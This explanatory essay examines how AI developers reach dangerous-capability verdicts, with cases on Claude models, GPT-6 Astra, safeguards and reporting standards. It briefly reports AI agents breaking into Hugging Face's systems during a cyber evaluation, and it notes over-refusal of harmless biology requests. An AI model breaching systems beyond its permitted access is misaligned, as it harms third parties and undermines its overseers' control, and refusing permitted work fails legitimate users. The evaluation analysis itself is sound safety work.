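The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With five steps and a 5% limit, the evaluator declares a step missing only if its p-value is 1% or less. This keeps the chance of wrongly declaring any step missing at or below 5%, however the tests are related.

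The Simes procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in order with limits of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. If any p-value is at or below its limit, the evaluator concludes that the model lacks at least one of the five steps.

A model might fail all 40 attempts at each of two steps and often succeed at the other three. A model with a 10% success rate at a step would fail 40 times in a row 1.5% of the time, so both failed steps have a p-value of 1.5%. Neither is below the Bonferroni limit of 1%, so the verdict is "cannot rule out". Under Simes, a second-smallest p-value below 2% is enough, so the verdict is "ruled out".

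Simes protects against the narrower error of concluding that some step is missing when none is. It suits a necessary-step argument, where the evaluator only has to show that at least one step is missing. But it does not identify the step, so a developer who relies on it can't later clear a new model on the grounds that the new model still lacks the same one. Its guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err together. Otherwise, the true error rate with five tests could reach about 11%.

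The right correction also depends on what the developer does with the results. Some developers act on each verdict separately, loosening biology safeguards when biology is ruled out and cyber safeguards when cyber is ruled out. Bonferroni then limits the chance that they loosen any safeguard because a test missed a dangerous capability. A developer that loosens safeguards only when every area is ruled out can test each area at the 5% level without a correction. Neither approach protects against a fault that affects every test, such as poor elicitation.

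### The argument about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic used a necessary-step argument in September 2026, when it judged that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and Anthropic wrote that the new model "did not improve on several of the weaknesses" that had disqualified the earlier one. It concluded that these weaknesses limit the model's ability to substitute for scarce experts.

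Anthropic had listed four disqualifying weaknesses in Mythos 5.1. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It showed poor strategic judgement, building on whatever framing the user gave it and missing how errors add up over a long project. It sometimes misreported the findings of published papers. And it was badly calibrated on technical detail, presenting guesses as firm estimates and proposing plans that ignored limits on laboratory space and staff.

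If a substitute for a world-leading specialist needs all four of the corresponding strengths, a model that lacks any one of them is not a substitute. This is why high scores elsewhere did not change the verdict. Anthropic describes its two automated tests for CB-2 as "necessary but insufficient". Mythos 5.1 exceeded a benchmark of notable capability on both, but under the "and" rule the verdict still depends on the remaining steps.

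The Bonferroni correction needs an error rate, which the reviewers' judgements don't have, but examining many qualities still raises the chance of finding a false weakness. Someone who examines 20 qualities with a 5% chance of error on each will find at least one false weakness 64% of the time. Naming the weaknesses beforehand guards against this. Anthropic named ideation and strategic judgement as disqualifying weaknesses in Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, and added the other two after its experts had tested Mythos 5.1. All four were therefore on record before the Opus 5.5 verdict, though the verdict's summary doesn't specify which of them remained.

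Identifying several weaknesses in the model, rather than one, also strengthens the argument. If four reasons each had an independent 50% chance of holding up, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. But these four are not independent, since they come largely from the same experts working with the same version of the model. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment posted on LessWrong, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2 but objects that the judgement depends too heavily on a small number of experts.

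### Are the steps necessary?

The premise is strong when judged by the wording of CB-2, because an adviser who has poor judgement and misreports the literature is a poor substitute for a rare specialist.

The argument is weaker as evidence about the harm itself. A team might build a new weapon by recombining published findings, without any idea that an expert would call original. Anthropic's reviewers thought Mythos 5.1 did this kind of recombining reliably. In *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for that model and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell below CB-2 but that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The argument can therefore support the claim that Opus 5.5 does not replace the specialist, but not the claim that it gives such a team no dangerous help.

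### Could someone else supply the missing step?

An attack requires that somebody supply each step, and that need not be the model. Each step is therefore an "or" inside the larger "and":

(model or team member or other tool has good judgement) and (model or team member or other tool has good ideas) and so on.

If the evaluator rules out good judgement in the model but can't rule it out in the team, the verdict on that step is "cannot rule out". The verdict on the whole attack is also "cannot rule out", unless the evaluator can rule out another step for both the model and the team.

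The wording of CB-2 excludes help from a world-leading specialist, because the model hasn't replaced the specialist if the team recruits one. The rest of the team can still use other software or several AI models. It is plausible that trained people would try this. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development".

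The evidence on whether a team could fill the gaps comes from Mythos 5.1 and is mixed. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Better prompts and supporting software partly fixed the model's weaknesses, but gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. In the crop-defence exercise, the team that scored highest for innovation was a generalist biologist and a language-model expert, so people working with the model could produce ideas that graders valued. But specialists noticed that several resistance genes conflicted, which the model had not flagged. When Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a harmful agent with the model's help, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

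Misreported papers and overconfident estimates are therefore the weakest grounds for "ruled out", since a competent scientist can check a paper or a figure. The lack of new ideas is a stronger reason because it persisted despite sustained effort, though the innovation score counts somewhat against it. An evaluator could test the premise directly by repeating the crop exercise with many more than five teams and letting them use any tool.

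On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) also reused the Opus 5.5 verdict, reasoning that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not reach CB-2 because Opus 5.5 does not. It cleared the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 by a similar comparison. This inference works if the new model is no better at the step the old one lacked, which being weaker on most tests doesn't establish. Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though it struggled to design new sequences from its predictions. Anthropic did have some direct evidence, since both models struggled with long, open-ended research tasks. Any mistake carried over from the Opus 5.5 verdict would matter more for these two models, because Anthropic released them with narrower biology safeguards.

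### What the truth tables lose

Kleene's rules use only the verdict on each part, so they ignore any connection between the parts. For example, "A or not A" comes out as unknown when A is unknown. The same thing can happen in a threat model. Suppose a target uses one of two security products, X or Y, and the evaluator has established that the model can evade both but doesn't know which one the target uses. One route requires that the target use X and that the model evade X. The other requires that the target not use X and that the model evade Y. Each route comes out as "cannot rule out", and so does joining them with "or", even though the attack works whichever product the target has. The rules can also give "cannot rule out" for a harmless model, as when an attack is impossible because its first step works only on targets with X and its second only on targets without X.

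The "thorough" method that Godefroid describes avoids both mistakes because it tries every way of settling the unknowns. This can take a lot of computation for large programs, but ten yes-or-no unknowns give only 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. An evaluator with a threat model of ordinary size therefore has little reason to accept the loss.

The tables also ignore how likely each part is. Suppose an evaluator can't rule out any of five necessary steps but thinks the model has only a 20% chance of being able to do each one. If the steps are independent, the chance that the model can do all five is about 0.03%, which the evaluator might call "ruled out". But the chance could be as high as 20% if one general improvement in reasoning would bring all five within reach together.

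Success rates cause a similar problem for "ruled in". If the cut-off is 10%, a model that succeeds at each of five steps 30% of the time may be ruled in on every step. But with a single attempt at each step, it would complete the whole sequence only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If the attacker can see when a step has failed and try it up to ten times, the figure rises to 87%. So to rule in the whole attack, an evaluator has to either test the sequence from start to finish or test the steps separately and establish how many attempts each one allows.

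## What to do after "cannot rule out"

Even a careful evaluation will often end in "cannot rule out", and the developer still has to decide which safeguards to apply. People are protected only if the developer treats this verdict like "ruled in", applying the higher level's safeguards at once and keeping them until an evaluator rules the capability out. Otherwise a developer could run a weak test, learn nothing and release the model as if it had passed.

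### Acting as though the model had crossed

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model could stay under the company's baseline protections, called ASL-2, only if Anthropic showed that the model was sufficiently far below each threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". To show this, Anthropic had to identify the most likely routes to harm, produce strong test evidence that the model lacked the skills for them, and show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not bring those skills out. It also had to forecast informally how far scores might rise before the next round of tests.

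The rule therefore covered models that nobody had shown to be dangerous. In a footnote, Anthropic said it expected "a substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk.

If Anthropic treated a model as having crossed the capability threshold, it had to upgrade to the ASL-3 protections and test again to confirm that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections. Evaluators then had to rule out a more extreme capability, which is usually easier. If the ASL-3 protections were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures, such as blocking some responses or using a weaker model for one subject. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete its weights.

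A default like this is only as strong as the safeguards it triggers. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the revision of 14 May 2025 meant that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not from theft by a few employees. Anthropic may be right, but it made the change in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 to a model.

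The current policy relies less on this rule. For AI systems that might sabotage the organisations using them, the threshold is whether it is "plausible" that they could do so with catastrophic results. An evaluator who cannot rule that out will usually have to concede that it is plausible, so the threshold itself already covers most "cannot rule out" verdicts. Anthropic also found it "overly rigid" to list specific controls for future capability levels, and now asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is contained. This leaves room for safeguards that nobody has invented yet, but a developer that wants to treat a model as having crossed one of these thresholds no longer has a list of controls to follow.

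### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as its first model under ASL-3, a step it had planned before it knew the test results. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was still far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3 but had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model whether or not it had established the need, so that they would be ready in time and it could start learning from their use.

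Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. The uplift it gave in the weapons-planning trial was also close to Anthropic's limit. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, was a little more direct in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Asked about a novice trying to make something like COVID, he said "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Anthropic described the release as "a precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

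Anthropic presented its decision to apply stronger protections to Opus 4 as proactive and said that its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But according to the same announcement, the policy required those protections for any model that the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below a threshold. Anthropic could choose to prepare the protections early, but it had to include them if it released Opus 4 without that determination.

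The company was still evaluating Opus 4 and said it might return to ASL-2 if it found that the model had not crossed the threshold. It gave no date for a decision and warned that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold.

Four months later, the question was still open. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) said that the company applied these protections to models when it could not rule out that they would give attackers meaningful help, and that so far this meant only the Opus 4 family. The post also described a 2024 laboratory trial with eight participants, some using a version of Claude and the others only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but the trial was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Its tasks were also too easy to leave much room for improvement, and even the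 participants without Claude did surprisingly well.

Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study to get a clearer answer. Active Site's trial of novices addressed the same question and could not rule out a doubling of the success rate, so it did not justify removing the protections.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a final verdict on Opus 4. Its February 2026 risk report still set out separate protections for "ASL-3 models", and its July 2026 policy commits it to maintaining or improving them. The question lost practical importance because newer models overtook Opus 4. By September 2026, Anthropic's summary of its tests stated that Mythos 5.1 had the CB-1 capability.

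OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs programs on a user's behalf. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* states that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry anyway and turned on the safeguards for that level.

More than 13 months later, OpenAI was still treating a model, now GPT-6 Astra, as High in biology as a precaution. Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests, but OpenAI suspected that two of those three were saturated. Astra passed one of those two only because OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which raised its score from 63% to 90%. OpenAI added that laboratory studies might eventually change its conclusion.

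### Astra, from 7 August to 1 September 2026

OpenAI's verdict on Astra's cyber capabilities remained unresolved for only 25 days. The company had rated earlier models no higher than High. In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded from a few days of internal tests and expert opinions that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day.

| Date in 2026 | Verdict on Critical | What OpenAI did |
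|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out | Began pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Cannot rule out | Reported that many Astra workloads were still paused and its largest planned training run was on hold |
| 28 August | Cannot rule out | Restarted a large training run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Ruled in | Announced that only a small group of testers would at first get the most advanced cyber abilities |
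| 3 September | Ruled in | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the verdict and a break-in as reasons for slowing down. Shortly before the slowdown, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while running a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the break-in. The verdict itself brought every use of Astra under the strictest security rules, because the model might be Critical.

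OpenAI reached the final verdict by replacing weak tests with better ones. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one that was already public. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently (*Path to Astra*, 2026). On that test, Astra did much better than its predecessor and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

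OpenAI's experts then set Astra to work on real software. They supervised it for safety and checked its results but could not offer ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, the model broke into a browser. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so the success might have been a false alarm. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Counterexample-guided refinement includes a similar check of whether a real run could follow a suspected path to an error. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

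Astra's results were more mixed in tests by Irregular, an outside evaluator. It solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, while the previous model solved 34. But it never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. One real success proves that an ability exists, so Astra's successes in OpenAI's tests still count despite these failures.

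They do bear on how far the ability extends. One of the two ways to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the expert-led tests that OpenAI describes cover only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI therefore had to judge that a model able to defeat these two targets would defeat others like them. That is plausible because both were widely used and well defended, and if the judgement is wrong, the result is a false alarm.

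The change to "ruled in" had little effect on how OpenAI handled the model, because the company had spent August building safeguards for the Critical level. It restarted the large training run four days before the final verdict, once the new security requirements were in place. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days after the designation. If OpenAI had waited for a definite answer before starting the safeguards, it would have had to choose on 1 September between a long delay and an unprotected release.

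### Finding out why the verdict is open

Developers have published little about how to settle a "cannot rule out" verdict. The cases above and the arithmetic of testing suggest first working out why the result was inconclusive, then picking a test that addresses that cause.

| Cause | Typical sign | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Too few trials | Few successes, but the upper bound is above the cut-off | Run a larger test of the same task |
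| Weak elicitation | The score still rises with a larger budget, or the model often refuses | Raise the budget, improve the tools, and test a version that does not refuse |
| Saturated or leaked test | Old and new models all score near the maximum, or the model recalls published answers | Write new tasks from material that the model cannot have seen |
| Poor proxy | The model passes, but experts doubt that it could do the harmful task | Test something closer to the harmful task |
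| Model near the line | The bounds are narrow and still include the cut-off | Stop testing and treat the model as capable |

The diagnosis matters because the wrong remedy wastes time. OpenAI would have learned nothing new about Astra from another thousand runs of ExploitBench. The eight-person laboratory trial was too small and its tasks were too easy, so a larger trial with the same tasks would have fixed only the first fault. Evaluators can begin by reading some transcripts, counting the refusals and seeing whether older models score just as well, since these checks take the least work.

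The evaluator should also know which results the next test can produce. A developer that commissions only easy proxy tasks may be able to rule out a dangerous capability, but it can never rule one in. OpenAI's experts ran a test that could show the model had the capability, and the results showed that it did.

When a test cannot rule out a capability because it had too few trials, the permitted error must be split between that test and the next one. Suppose a model succeeded in 2 of 50 attempts, giving an upper bound of 12.1% against a cut-off of 10%. If the model's true success rate is 4%, a new test of 116 attempts with up to six successes allowed has an 82% chance of ruling the capability out. If the true rate is instead at the cut-off, the new test alone would wrongly rule the capability out 4.8% of the time. But the first test could also have made that mistake, which brings the total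 chance of error to about 8%. To keep the total below 5%, the second test needs 161 attempts with up to eight successes allowed.

If the model's true rate were 9%, even a single test would need more than 5,000 attempts for an 80% chance of ruling the capability out. Few evaluators can run that many, and the result would be of little use, because a threshold is a rough judgement about where serious danger begins and a model just below it is almost as worrying as one just above. Anthropic's 2025 policy reflected this by letting the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, limit further training of a model that was barely below a threshold until the ASL-3 measures were in place.

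An open verdict also needs a deadline and someone responsible for it. Under the same policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and had to share it with the board before deployment. The one-month target applied to this first decision, but the policy set no limit on how long a model could stay in the provisional state that followed.

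OpenAI uses a small version of this arrangement, specifying who decides, by when, and what happens if they don't know, when its monitoring flags a possible serious security violation by a model in training. The teams on call have 30 minutes to establish that the flag is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

When the deadline for resolving a "cannot rule out" verdict about a model passes, the safeguards should stay in place, because loosening them would reward the developer for delay. The developer should instead change how it describes the model. It can announce that it now treats the model as capable and state what new evidence would reopen the question. The verdict's owner should preferably be someone whose work does not depend on the release, since both a quick "ruled out" and an endless "cannot rule out" can suit a product team.

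### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

While the verdict on Astra was open, nobody outside OpenAI could use the model, so most of the burden fell on the company. It reported great expense and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Defenders also had to wait for a tool that is unusually good at finding flaws, but they got some benefit from the tests because OpenAI had Astra write up the flaws it had found, with proposed repairs, and sent these to the software's maintainers.

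Opus 4 was already on sale while its verdict was open, so the safeguards also inconvenienced customers. Anthropic called false positives inevitable but expected them to affect only a narrow range of requests. Its classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, and the company let vetted organisations apply for exemptions.

Such exemptions made a large difference in OpenAI's tests of Astra. Security teams often need to build a working attack to find out whether a flaw is serious. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with the ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, an access programme for vetted defenders. For simulated attacks on an organisation's own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. At launch, only a limited set of organisations had this access. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would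 prevent some legitimate defensive work by businesses and agencies.

The Critical designation accounts for only part of that gap. OpenAI's previous model, which it rated High, had completed only 5% and 8% of the same tasks under its ordinary safeguards, so defenders without special access were already getting little help with this kind of work. They lost more help with Astra mainly because Astra could do more of the tasks.

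Biologists were affected too. On OpenAI's test of harmless biology requests, the share that the model wrongly refused rose from 1.1% for the previous model to 2.2% for Astra. The verdict on biology was the same for both models, so a developer can make safeguards more or less burdensome without changing the verdict. It has good reason to reduce the burden while a verdict is open, because in the cost formula, less burdensome temporary safeguards widen the range in which it makes sense to wait for better evidence.

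### Does it let developers avoid saying yes?

A developer may prefer "cannot rule out" because it sounds less alarming than "our model can help people make biological weapons". Once the safeguards are in place, the developer also has little reason to pay for a study that might force it to say the second. Anthropic never had to say whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, although the model exceeded the upper cut-off on one of the two virology tasks.

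The default removes most of the benefit of this evasion, because a developer that leaves the verdict open avoids an embarrassing admission but must still put the same safeguards in place as for "ruled in". OpenAI was quick to give a "ruled in" verdict on Astra, but its safeguards were nearly ready, which is when such an admission is easiest. A developer with no safeguards to offer would be under more pressure to keep the question open.

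People outside the company also need to know whether the model has the capability. A government deciding whether to screen orders for synthetic DNA, or another developer about to publish the weights of a similar model, learns much more from "this model can do it" than from "we aren't sure". The default doesn't help them. A written cut-off for "ruled in" does, because the developer then has to report whether the results met it. A deadline after which the developer must explain what is still missing also helps.

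### Can a provisional verdict last for ever?

Both Opus 4 and OpenAI's precautionary rating in biology support this worry.

A permanent "cannot rule out" does limited damage when the safeguards are narrow and models are improving quickly. Later models will probably cross the threshold, so the developer would need the same protections within a year or two. Meanwhile, it can reduce the burden on users by improving its classifiers and exempting people it has vetted. It would make little sense to run a months-long laboratory trial to remove protections from a model that customers are about to stop using.

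The damage is much greater if the safeguards for the higher level do not exist yet, because the default then means stopping. A developer can tolerate a pause of a few weeks, as OpenAI did in August, but an indefinite pause is hard to sustain while competitors continue. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, though it still says it would strongly consider pausing.

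A developer can reduce this risk by building the safeguards for the next level before any model needs them, as Anthropic did between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. OpenAI has started to do the same for biology. It judged that Astra does not reach the Critical level, since the model scored below the indicative threshold on all four of OpenAI's current tests. But OpenAI is already working out which safeguards a future model would need, with advice from a two-day workshop of 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists.

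## Checking a published verdict

Most people who rely on a verdict, such as regulators, customers and rival developers, see only the published report and have to judge from it how well the evidence supports the conclusion. Seven questions cover most of what can go wrong.

| Question | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim? | The versions of the threshold and the model, and the attacker and period that the verdict covers |
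| Did the developer fix the rule beforehand? | The cut-offs, and the date on which the developer set them |
| What result would have changed the verdict? | A possible result that would have led to each of the other two verdicts |
| How large was the test? | The number of tasks, attempts and people, with the uncertainty in the result |
| How hard did evaluators try to bring out the ability? | The active safeguards, the tools, the token budget and the treatment of refusals |
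| Which premises support "ruled out"? | The reasons to expect that a dangerous model would have done better |
| What follows from doubt? | The safeguards that apply after an inconclusive result, and what would lift them |

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned most of these questions into a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts. Developers who follow it state which results would rule a capability in or out, which model version they tested, and how many times they ran the test. They also list "falsification" conditions, which are results that would show their conclusion is wrong, and say whether they registered these in advance. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

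Two items on the standard's list are easy to overlook: how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation. A verdict that a team reached in two days over its own biologists' objections deserves less trust than a unanimous one reached in a month, even if the scores are identical.

A verdict can be wrong even if its report gets a good grade under STREAM. The checklist, by McCaslin and colleagues, is for grading the reporting and not the evaluation, so a weak test can score well if the developer describes it fully. It also has no item on what the developer does after an inconclusive result. An auditor has to read the developer's policy to find that out.

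### The critics of 2025

According to two 2025 analyses, one by Ho and Berg for the research group Epoch AI and one on LessWrong, developers' evaluation reports often did not support their conclusions. The complaint on LessWrong was that models often scored well on tests of dangerous knowledge, but companies seldom explained why those scores were compatible with safety.

McCaslin and colleagues found similar faults. Reports left out basic details of method, or compared a model with human performance without making clear how expert the humans were. Readers often could not tell whether a low score came from a weak model or from poor elicitation. OpenAI also changed a published test of laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open-ended questions for its model o3. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can interpret the new scores only if they know exactly what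 changed.

Reporting on how tests are run has improved since then. For its test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic now states that 57 people took it, with two to three hours each, and that each model made eight attempts with a budget of a million tokens. It also identifies which results came from an earlier version of the model. But Anthropic has dropped its paired cut-offs for the virology tests, so readers learn less than before about which results would have changed its verdict.

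### Claude Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons

In September 2026, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic had already called its decision on the previous model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment" than those on earlier models, and it found Mythos 5.1 modestly more capable than Mythos 5.

Mythos 5.1 passed both automated tests for CB-2, but passing is not enough to rule the capability in, so the verdict depends on exercises with people.

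In one exercise, experts planned attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. No expert has yet given any model a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which is about a 3, and a third gave it 0. The chemists' ratings therefore differed by about three points, which is more than the one-point gap between a 3 and a 4.

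An outside review posted on LessWrong estimated that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, only three of them in chemistry. If none of three experts gives the top rating, as many as 63% of similar experts might still give it, at the usual 5% error rate. With nine experts, the figure is 28%. Several ratings of 4 would presumably have changed Anthropic's verdict, but Anthropic does not state how many would have been enough.

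The crop-defence exercise, by contrast, is evidence of the substitution that CB-2 describes, though for a defensive task. Frontier Design Group, which ran it with Anthropic, concluded that generalist biologists using the model largely overcame their lack of specialist expertise in that scenario, and Anthropic agrees. Seven of the nine participants who were asked thought the task impossible without the model. However, Anthropic gave more weight to the model's poor judgement and lack of new ideas. That may be correct, but without a rule for weighing the two, an outsider cannot check how Anthropic did so.

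Elicitation is another source of doubt. Participants in these exercises generally used an earlier version of the model that did not refuse requests, and Anthropic suspects that the disqualifying weaknesses were worse in this version. If so, the exercises understated what the final model can do. Anthropic writes that this modestly reduces its confidence.

The LessWrong reviewers raised a different elicitation problem. They estimated that the human participants in the RNA test had two to ten times the resources of the model, whose million tokens would cost about $50. The objection is fair but hardly affects the verdict, because a larger budget could only have raised the model's score on a test it had already passed, and passing that test could not rule the capability in.

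The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2. They were more concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's biological abilities, although it had arranged one for AI research.

"Probably does not cross" is weaker than "ruled out". Anthropic gives no cut-off or error rate for the deciding exercises, and its evidence that the weaknesses persist comes from only a small number of users. The published evidence therefore supports "cannot rule out". The choice of verdict had little immediate effect, because Anthropic restricted access to sensitive biology research anyway. But because it recorded the verdict as "not crossed", those restrictions are voluntary, and it can lift them without showing that the capability is absent.

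Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results of a new exercise. Graders estimated that specialists would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict and asked what higher number would have changed it. Anthropic could answer before the next exercise by publishing the feasibility score at which it would stop claiming that a model falls short.

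### A verdict from sixteen people

Most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability were saturated by February 2026, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge Claude Opus 4.6. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. One was that the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 49%. In the earlier cost example, the developer needed a probability below 0.2% to release a model with ordinary safeguards, and this survey could not have distinguished a probability that low from 49%.

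Five of the 16 employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic could accurately have reported that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

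Following up on only the worrying answers biases a survey even if nobody pressures the employees who gave them. Employees who misread the question get a chance to correct a mistaken "likely" but not a mistaken "unlikely". Surveyors can avoid this bias by following up with everyone or nobody, and deciding which before the answers arrive.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Respondents first read that the survey was one of Anthropic's main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an answer option for a chance below 1%. It also doubted that employees can accurately judge how much a model could do with better tools, especially a model they have barely used.

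METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a whole field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's original report alone. An auditor can therefore accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it, and should report both judgments, because months of harmless public use will not be available as evidence for the next model.

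The review also improved the record. METR (2026) published two versions, and the second accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, including one about the employee who had not answered.

### From "not crossed" to "may imminently meet"

In June, METR (2026) ran the next-generation Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and again could not establish an upper bound on the model's ability. It still judged the model unlikely to automate research projects lasting several weeks. Because METR stated both, readers could see that the tests had ended in "cannot rule out" and that the conclusion about research projects was a judgement.

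Anthropic's August risk report rated the danger from automated research as low. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports", because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic also saw early signs that progress might be accelerating.

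Anthropic has something close to a proper cut-off for the first part of the threshold, full substitution for its research staff. In its internal test CoBench, a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its staff would score at least 85%. In the August report, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, as Mowshowitz recounts.

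Failing CoBench can therefore count against substitution if the skill is necessary and the evaluators elicited it. Anthropic noticed that Mythos 5.1 tended to end its investigations early, which may have lowered its score, but did not think the effect was large. The company gives most weight to its staff's daily experience with the model, which often stated guesses as facts and left important claims unchecked.

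The second part concerns the pace of progress. Anthropic wrote in September that it saw no sustained doubling of that pace attributable to AI, but that its indicators lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used much more internal information and reached a different conclusion. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

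With a cut-off of 2, the three-region rule gives "cannot rule out" for this interval. Even if substitution is ruled out, the verdict on the whole threshold is also "cannot rule out", because one of the two routes has not been ruled out.

Others drew firmer conclusions from the same evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and when it released Mythos 5.2 a few days later, it still did not treat the threshold as crossed. Mowshowitz disputed that decision. Mowshowitz's central estimate is about 1.9, so the difference between the two sides is far smaller than the uncertainty.

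Cotra also checked whether a doubling was plausible. Capabilities grow through more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows as before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour, because the labour needed grows with the square of the speedup. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest improvements are found first.

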